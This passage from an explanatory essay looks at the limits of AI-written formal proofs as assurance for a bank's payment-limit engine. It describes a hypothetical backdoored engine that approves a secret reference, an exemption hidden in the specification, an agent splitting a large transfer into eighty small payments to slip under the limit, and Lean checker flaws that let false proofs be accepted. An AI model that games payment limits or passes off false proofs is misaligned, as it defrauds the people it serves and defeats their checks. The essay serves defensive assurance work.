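The payment-limit engine is tiny by comparison. Almost any supplier should now be able to afford a proof that the engine's binary obeys the limit, so the bank can reasonably ask for one.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced the widest project so far, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that the compiled test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Rocq checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's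 *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

These proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. A bank whose servers use Intel chips runs different binaries, which the proofs do not cover.

Which property was proved matters even more. E* returns ALLOW when it sees the secret reference, and it does so without crashing, so it could pass a proof of memory safety as easily as E. Memory safety is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a program, but it doesn't show that an engine is honest. The bank should ask for the specification whenever a supplier describes an engine as verified.

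### Errors in the specification, the policy and the inputs

A separate Anthropic experiment suggests that finding bugs through proofs depends heavily on the specification. Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, which no computer checked. It found eight when it had to infer the intended rule from the source code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

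But someone has to supply the right rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells help with this, but others make similar points. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the verified code.

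A dishonest supplier could put the exception in the specification itself, perhaps as a clause that exempts "settlement references" from the limit. E* would then have a valid proof. The payment specification is two lines long and easy to read, and the bank should write its own. A specification of thousands of lines needs the same suspicious review as source code.

The policy can also be bad when the specification is right. An agent can move 80,000 by making eighty payments of 1,000, and an honest engine will allow them all because the policy sets no daily limit.

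A proof also does not establish that the inputs are true. The theorem is about p.amount, the number in the request. If the enforcement point sends the engine 800 and then pays 80,000, the engine has still done what the specification requires.

### Errors in the hardware model and the checker

A proof about a binary relies on a mathematical model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the model published by RISC-V International, which maintains the architecture, and found a bug in it. A proof based on a faulty model can be logically valid and still not hold on a real chip. A correct proof can also fail to hold if the chip has been sabotaged or damaged.

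The proof checker is trusted code too. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI systems are well suited to writing proofs because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. He considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker because the checker is small and verified.

Events in 2026 weakened the second half of this argument. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel flaw, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. That flaw did not affect the procedure recommended for checking proofs from untrusted people, but six days later Lean fixed another flaw that did affect it. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this second flaw. It had a different bug, however, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second Lean flaw, showed that one false proof could exploit both.

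The flaw became known after someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, on 25 July. The developers had a fix three days later, according to Openwall's timeline (2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. This time the fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

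Kleppmann is still mostly right about honest mistakes, because a model that writes nonsense is very unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident. But the bank's proof comes from a supplier who may be trying to deceive it, so the bank should check the proof on its own computer with at least two up-to-date checkers. It should also keep the proof and check it again whenever somebody finds another flaw.
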